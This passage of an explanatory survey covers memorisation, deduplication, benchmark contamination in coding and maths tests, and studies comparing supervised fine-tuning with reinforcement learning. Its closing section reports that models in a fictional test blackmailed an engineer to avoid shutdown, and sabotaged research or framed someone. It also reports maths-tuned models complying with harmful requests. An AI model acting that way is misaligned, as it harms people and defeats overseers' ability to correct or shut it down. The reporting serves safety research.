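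The description-length formula of Marty and colleagues shows why a model memorises such a sentence. Suppose storing the sentence takes 400 bits and saves 400 bits each time it appears. Memorising it then saves nothing overall if it appears once, but almost 24 million bits if it appears 60,000 times. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites an empirical finding that models generate a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

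Deduplication removes the extra copies before training. One method deletes documents that are nearly the same as another. A second looks for any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Comparing every pair of strings would take far too long, so the software sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows it, which puts repeated strings next to each other.

Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Carlini and colleagues later tested the same models by prompting them with training text. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained without deduplication could complete 3.6%, compared with 1.2% for the model trained after exact deduplication. Exact deduplication made no difference for passages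 with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed many near-copies.

How strictly developers define a duplicate matters when they remove repeated text from training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found only slightly less extractable text in Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, and attributed this to a deduplication method that was too coarse. Differentially private training doesn't solve the problem of missed duplicates, because thousands of copies of a passage can still have a large combined influence.

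Deduplication also doesn't prevent repetition from several passes over the data. A passage with one remaining copy still comes up 32 times in 32 passes. The studies of limited data chose their settings by the loss on held-out text, which doesn't reveal copying, so the settings that predict best may still make some passages easier to extract. The risk should be greatest when the model could store most of its training set. Morris and colleagues trained small models on every passage hundreds of times, yet the models trained on the largest deduplicated datasets completed training passages no more often than new ones.

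## 2024 onwards: test questions in the training data

A held-out test measures generalisation only if its questions stay out of the training data. Developers can easily ensure this when they split their own dataset, but not when they train a language model on a large part of the public web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. A crawler that gathers trillions of words also collects test questions, often with the answers beside them. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in the training data.

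In the example of the ten sums, the table of stored answers would have passed the held-out test if the training data had also included 4+3 and 8+3 from another source. Developers can also make a test less reliable by repeatedly choosing models by their scores on it, but contamination can do this before anyone has used the test.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and it has memorised a share c of the test answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score is then

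a + c × (1 − a)

A model that has memorised 10% of the answers scores 64% if its true accuracy is 60%, and 19% if its true accuracy is 10%. Contamination therefore inflates scores most for weak models and on hard tests. Adding more questions from the same source narrows the margin of error but does not reduce this inflation.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is as exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

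Training data can also contain a paraphrase of a test question, or the solution without the question. For example, coding benchmarks often ask a model to fix a bug that programmers fixed years ago, and any later copy of the software contains the corrected code.

Some test questions contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification (2026)* cites a manual check of coding tasks in which 32.67% of the successful fixes had a solution in the problem report or its comments. A model can copy such a solution without having memorised it.

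An agent that searches the web can find answers during the test, even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They used a list of address patterns to find links to a benchmark, and measured the longest stretch of text shared with a question to find pages that contain its text. They had a language model judge whether a page also gave the answer.

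One study's main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and got 97.5% of those right. Across six benchmarks, leaked answers raised scores by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark. Testers can prevent agents from retrieving answers by blocking such pages or running the agent in a closed environment, but neither measure removes an answer stored in a model's parameters.

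### Freshly written questions

One check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new sets, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after all the checks and a final step to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8k. The researchers named the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

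The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8k existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single score on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points, so a small gap for one model could be due to chance. Nearly every size and version of the Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new set, which is stronger evidence. Models that gave GSM8k's test problems a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests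 that they had partly memorised those problems.

The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. If its true accuracy is 95%, memorising a fifth of the answers adds only one point to its score. Fresh questions therefore reveal inflated scores, but they can miss contamination in a strong model. The models that did drop could also do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

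Fresh questions cost a lot to write, and once public they can end up in training data. Some benchmarks instead keep adding dated questions, so that testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, which sorts programming problems by date. This method requires a reliable date for the end of training and leaves fewer questions to test on. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, or closely resemble them.

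### Truncated questions and random rewards

A model that can recite the end of a test question has probably seen it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this idea to investigate a strange result in reinforcement learning. Developers often use this method to improve a model's mathematics, giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Other researchers had reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved even when the reward was random, while Llama models gained little or nothing.

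Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped it, or it might have memorised the test problems, so that training only made the answers easier to retrieve. To check for memorisation, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and recorded how often its continuation matched the rest of the question exactly, and how often it contained the right answer.

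| Model and benchmark | Rest of the question reproduced | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MATH-500 is an old, public benchmark, while this version of LiveMathBench came out in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models. The AIME gives a closer comparison because it is held every year. The Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones, though each year has only 30 problems. The method detects only near-exact recall, so a model that scores zero could still have seen paraphrases or solutions.

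The researchers then generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length and validated it on another 300. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most marginal gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

They attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. On average, random rewards don't push the probability either way while it stays within 20% of its earlier value. They push it up if it falls below that range and down if it rises above it. A token that starts at 85% can't rise above the range, because the upper limit would be 102%, so only the upward push can act on it. A token that starts at 50% can be pushed in both directions, and the pushes largely cancel. Random rewards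 therefore strengthen whatever the model was already nearly sure of, which on memorised problems includes the right answer.

The probe is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500, but the evidence that contamination caused the gains from random rewards is less conclusive. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the researchers rewarded answers by how close they were to the correct value, so the two experiments differed in more than whether the model had seen the questions. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model learning the test's chat format, which had lowered its score before training.

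### Equivalent questions

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for text that appears in both. GPT-3's developers looked for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test question, and GPT-4's developers looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. Both searches can miss a paraphrased question, or a program that does the same job with different variable names.

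Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched Olmo 3's data by meaning, in three steps:

1. Use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. For each test question, find the training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. Have another language model judge whether learning to solve the training text would be enough to solve the test question.

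They covered all of the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the general text. Even so, they found equivalents for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best of the standard filters removed 6.5% of these equivalents. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

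Embedding search also has limits. It requires access to the training data, which few developers allow. Texts with similar embeddings often share only a topic. When checked against human labels, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the two problems only partly overlapped.

To measure the effect of such data, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the questions in one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, contains stories that take several steps of reasoning to solve, and its related benchmark consists of detective puzzles.

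| Benchmark and extra training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, most varied equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
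| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

On MuSR, the gain was about the same for both halves, so memorised answers can explain hardly any of it. The model had learned how to handle MuSR's kind of story. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't equivalents had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalisation" if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions can't reveal this, because scores on those questions rise too.

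Other results fit the pattern less well. Equivalents of MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval, a related programming benchmark, by nearly 12 points. On ZebraLogic, equivalents gave little or no benefit, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may be too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning.

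Half a benchmark is a lot to include in training data, so the researchers also tested a more realistic amount. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP question. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR questions. Accuracy on the other MuSR questions ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. Four equivalents per question may also be unrealistically many for MuSR, since Olmo 3's data contain none, while basic programming tasks like those in MBPP are common on the web.

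The improvement is real for someone who wants a model to solve stories like MuSR's, but it misleads people who take the score as a measure of general reasoning. Hardt proposes giving models equal training before a test to remove such differences between them.

### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination had its most public consequences in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without access to the project's tests. It passes if the patch makes the tests for that problem succeed without breaking any others.

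Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task, and in August 2024 released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted its scores with every major new model. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated why and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

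One cause was faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the problem report. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. For example, one original patch had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

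These faults would exist even if no model had been trained on the benchmark, and they lower capable models' scores. The roughly 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

Contamination raises scores, and the faulty tests helped to expose it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, based on the Django software, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

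OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another patch word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the description and the patch. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The company doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall.

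Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide such figures for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each problem report a piece at a time, without any code, and noted whether the model supplied specific details it hadn't been given. For every model, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where a model named the right file or function, which familiarity with a well-known project might explain. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests, which is harder to explain without memorisation.

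OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It also advised benchmark publishers to protect their benchmarks with passwords, and developers to filter their training data strictly for canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of meaningless text that publishers put in a benchmark's files. Developers can discard any document that contains it, and if a model can recite the string, its training data probably included some of those files. Filtering misses questions that were copied without the string, and bug fixes that were public before anyone made a benchmark from them.

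### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's tests for memorised answers had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model had reproduced a complete patch. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, reports an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

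This audit concerned faulty tasks, not contamination. Some tests were too strict and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading, which lowers scores. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass, which raises scores. The audit therefore doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 of the tasks were sound, depending on the review. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that checked too little can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks according to the agents, or 69 according to the engineers. The model must therefore have met some unstated or misleading requirements, either by guessing well from the surrounding code or by remembering the original patch.

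The companies have acknowledged the second possibility. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. *SWE Atlas (2026)*, which introduces another coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench versions for memorised problems and left those problems out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of such checks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. He objects that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the second score themselves.

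### How much memory adds to coding scores

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which tasks a model had probably seen, using only its text output and the public history of the code. They first looked for pieces of code that recur within a project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model completes these more often than chance would allow, its training data probably included the project. They then checked whether each task's fix was still present in the last version of the code before the model's training ended. The procedure was fairly accurate on open models with known training data (AUC around 0.9).

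On SWE-bench Verified, this usually left 174 of the 500 tasks as probably clean. The best system studied, from a set released in 2025 or earlier, solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of the clean ones. The top ten systems scored 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks, in relative terms. On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, the drop was over 20%, as one would expect if memorised answers help most with hard questions. However, only about 25 of those tasks were clean. The relative drop was 42.5% for models from 2023 and as low as 5.2% for those from 2025.

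The clean tasks may differ from the others in difficulty, since many count as clean only because programmers later rewrote the code in question. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models original and altered versions of the same tasks. To alter a task, they reworded the problem report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

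| Model and tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks created after its release | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Rewording the report alone had little or no effect, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested. With the altered code, the models also took far more steps looking for the right place to make a change.

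The unchanged score on newer tasks suggests that the alterations alone don't make a task harder, but that score represents only 19 solved tasks. If the alterations had hurt as much as they did on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini would have lost four or five of them, and chance could hide a loss that small. Chen and colleagues also removed more than memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django well works faster because its names are familiar, and losing that advantage doesn't show that the programmer had memorised the fix. The drops therefore measure how much the models rely on familiar code, and only part of that reliance is contamination.

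*SWE Atlas* reports a different check, in which leading models' successful solutions to its tasks looked little like the original programmers' patches. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will be the same each time and a reasoned one will vary. However, identical answers alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because a simple bug may have only one natural fix.

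### New problems and repeated questions

Contamination is a poor explanation for what the best models can do now. The 2024 arithmetic test found little inflation in the strongest models of its day, and the BenchChecker analysis found that the effect on SWE-bench Verified shrank as models improved. Problems that nobody had solved provide stronger evidence, because their answers can't have been in the training data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

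But a model with real ability can also have an inflated score, and success on a famous problem doesn't show how often the model gets ordinary questions right. Kelly and colleagues at Google studied the second point with 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same task. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

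The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. A stricter score is the probability of being right on all 16 tries, four at each of the four questions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates add up over 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of tries, and if those errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

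Memorised questions don't seem to be the main cause of these failures. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the variants, but among the top 12 models, consistency on originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. A model that failed in a family usually missed just one of the four questions, and models from different companies tended to miss the same one. A language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as visual errors, such as miscounting objects that partly hide each other.

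In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a condition that the solution depended on. The model repeated a memorised answer instead of reasoning through the new question. On an ordinary contaminated test, that answer would have been scored as correct, because the riddle would have appeared in its usual form.

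These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private. As the public questions spread across the web, later models may do better on them than on the private ones. If that gap grows from one generation of models to the next, contamination is a likely cause.

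## 2025 onwards: fine-tuning language models on narrow data

Contamination lets a model do well on a test without the general ability the test is meant to measure. Fine-tuning can have the same result even if the data contain no test questions. Developers fine-tune a model that has already learned from general text by training it further on a much smaller, more specialised dataset, such as solved mathematics problems or good replies to harmful requests. The dataset can't cover everything people will later ask, so developers rely on the model to apply what it learned more widely.

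### Two ways to learn from the same questions

Supervised fine-tuning pairs each question with a written answer and trains the model to imitate that answer by making every token in it more probable.

Reinforcement learning needs only the question and a way to check answers. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method gives each answer the weight

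(its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

Reinforcement learning gets much more data than supervised fine-tuning from the same questions. Suppose training makes ten passes over 1,000 questions. Supervised fine-tuning with one answer per question repeats the same 1,000 answers ten times. In reinforcement learning, the model can produce 80,000 different answers if it writes eight new ones per question on every pass.

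### Changing the rules of a card game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training, and as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

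The researchers also tested the model on unfamiliar images while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, it was tested on red ones, and after training on routes in New York, it was tested on routes in other cities. Both training methods used the same amount of computing and started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning.

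| What changed in the test | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
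| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words give the share of single moves that were correct. When the card values changed, reinforcement learning gained only 3 or 4 points, so most of the difference between the methods came from the losses under supervised fine-tuning. The scores for other cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18 routes. If those are the actual counts, supervised fine-tuning lost only one route.

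In these experiments, reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling replies that earned no reward, and it never improved. If the model had already had too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the changed rule. The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from the checker. It raised the score under the changed card values by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts per game, but by only 0.48 points with one attempt.

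Every prompt in the training data gave the value of a king as 10, so a model could fit all the examples without using that part of the prompt. The ten sums whose second digit was always 3 had the same defect.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this defect explained the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts for Sokoban always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. After supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original words and none with the new ones.

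Lin and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the ability to play or was not following the instructions. They built a version of the game in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was not following the new instructions.

They then gave each training example its own random words for the four moves and stated the meanings in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they trained models on answers that included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

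| Training | Sokoban, original words | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 10 | Cards, all worth 7 | Cards, worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 25% | 6% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 70% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
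| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 87% | 80% |

Varying the instructions taught the model to read them, but it didn't help with harder puzzles and hardly helped with the card values that Chu and colleagues used in their test. Those values require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so the test changed the difficulty of the task as well as the instructions. Worked reasoning did improve the model's results on that test.

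Lin and colleagues showed that the content of the training data could account for the failure, since they left the training method unchanged. Their comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable. For each model, they reported the version with the best average across the test scores, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. Their reinforcement learning also worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. That worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question from it and discarded the wrong ones.

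### Training length, data and the starting model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied whether training on one subject improves a model's performance in others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no earlier fine-tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all at most other tasks, as earlier studies had reported.

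Training then continued for eight passes. On several tasks outside mathematics, performance fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level. A researcher who stopped early could therefore have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise. The model's replies grew longer as performance fell and shorter as it recovered. At their longest, they often repeatedly followed unproductive lines of reasoning.

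To separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules with 640 updates each.

| Problems | Passes | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| About 20,000 | 1 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| About 20,000 | 8 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

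Eight passes over an eighth of the problems worked better than one pass over all of them. In pretraining, by contrast, repeated text was at best almost as good as fresh text. Ren and colleagues attribute the benefit of repetition to the difficulty of fitting long reasoning. More varied problems still helped when the number of passes was the same, although the last schedule also processed eight times as many examples per update. Clear overfitting appeared only after 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

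The quality of the answers also mattered. Training on a collection of lower-quality solutions reduced the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on worked reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised the programming score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. The model gained less from varied mathematics problems whose solutions left out the long reasoning, which suggests that the game data had taught it habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Smaller models gained little from the same kind of data, and some got worse. They tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits.

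These experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise across subjects under the right conditions. Finding out whether it generalises as well as reinforcement learning would require comparing the two methods on similar data.

### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers per problem, raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built supervised fine-tuning datasets that matched different parts of what reinforcement learning had used.

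| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Examples | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| One correct answer for each problem solved during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 examples |
| As many correct answers per problem as in reinforcement learning | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
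| As many answers per problem, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About as good as reinforcement learning |

Training on the last dataset also took about as much computation as reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues ran a separate check to rule out computation as the cause of the improvement. About 70% of the answers in this dataset were wrong, but imitating them still helped. The researchers suggest that wrong answers often contain correct intermediate steps.

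The source of the answers mattered as well as their number. With one answer per problem, answers from the model that had gone through reinforcement learning worked better than answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70% from the reinforcement-learning model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better than either source alone. With 138,000 examples, the best of the mixtures tried had 90% from the reinforcement-learning model, and training on it gave better results outside mathematics than reinforcement learning did.

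Part of the original gap may come from the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores roughly 10%, the model trained on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often didn't give its choice in a format the scoring program could read.

Hou and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation, based on rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, many of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones, which is almost inevitable because they counted a method as covered once it appeared 100 times. Better evidence is that, on other subjects, models fine-tuned on more answers used the uncommon methods more often and solved more questions with them.

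They also analysed a very simple transformer that chooses between K correct methods for each question. Supervised fine-tuning copies the frequencies in its data, so a rare method gets little weight. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct method equally, and in this model it learns them all equally well. Suppose only one of the methods can solve a new question. For large K, supervised fine-tuning succeeds if that method makes up at least 1/ln K of the training answers, but gives the right answer at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less. With 1,000 methods, those shares are about 14% and 0.1%. The analysis assumes a model that starts with no preference between methods, but a pretrained model already prefers some.

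Supervised fine-tuning therefore causes memorisation under narrower conditions than the title of the 2025 study suggests. A model that imitates one short answer per question, under instructions that never change, can learn to ignore the instructions. More varied prompts, worked reasoning and more answers per question can each reduce the problem. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because it generates varied answers that nobody has to collect. Lin and Hou both relied on models trained with reinforcement learning for their best data. But the method can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and a higher score afterwards isn't proof of a new skill, because random rewards also raised scores.

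### Training models to behave well

Training on a narrow dataset can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the dataset's subject. Ren and colleagues report that training on mathematics with long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models' written reasoning included excuses, such as that an answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training answers had no long reasoning.

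The question of how far training carries over also arises when developers fine-tune models to behave well. In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while in the scenario it could act by itself, for instance by sending emails. The training data was consistent with behaving well only in chats as well as with behaving well everywhere, much as the levels of CoinRun were consistent with both running right and getting the coin.

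The team first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like those it would be tested on. They generated thousands of scenarios in which the model could achieve its goal by unethical means, and kept only the transcripts in which it refused. They then ran three tests of whether the model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted to.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
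|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with better ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final revision | 3 million tokens | 19% |

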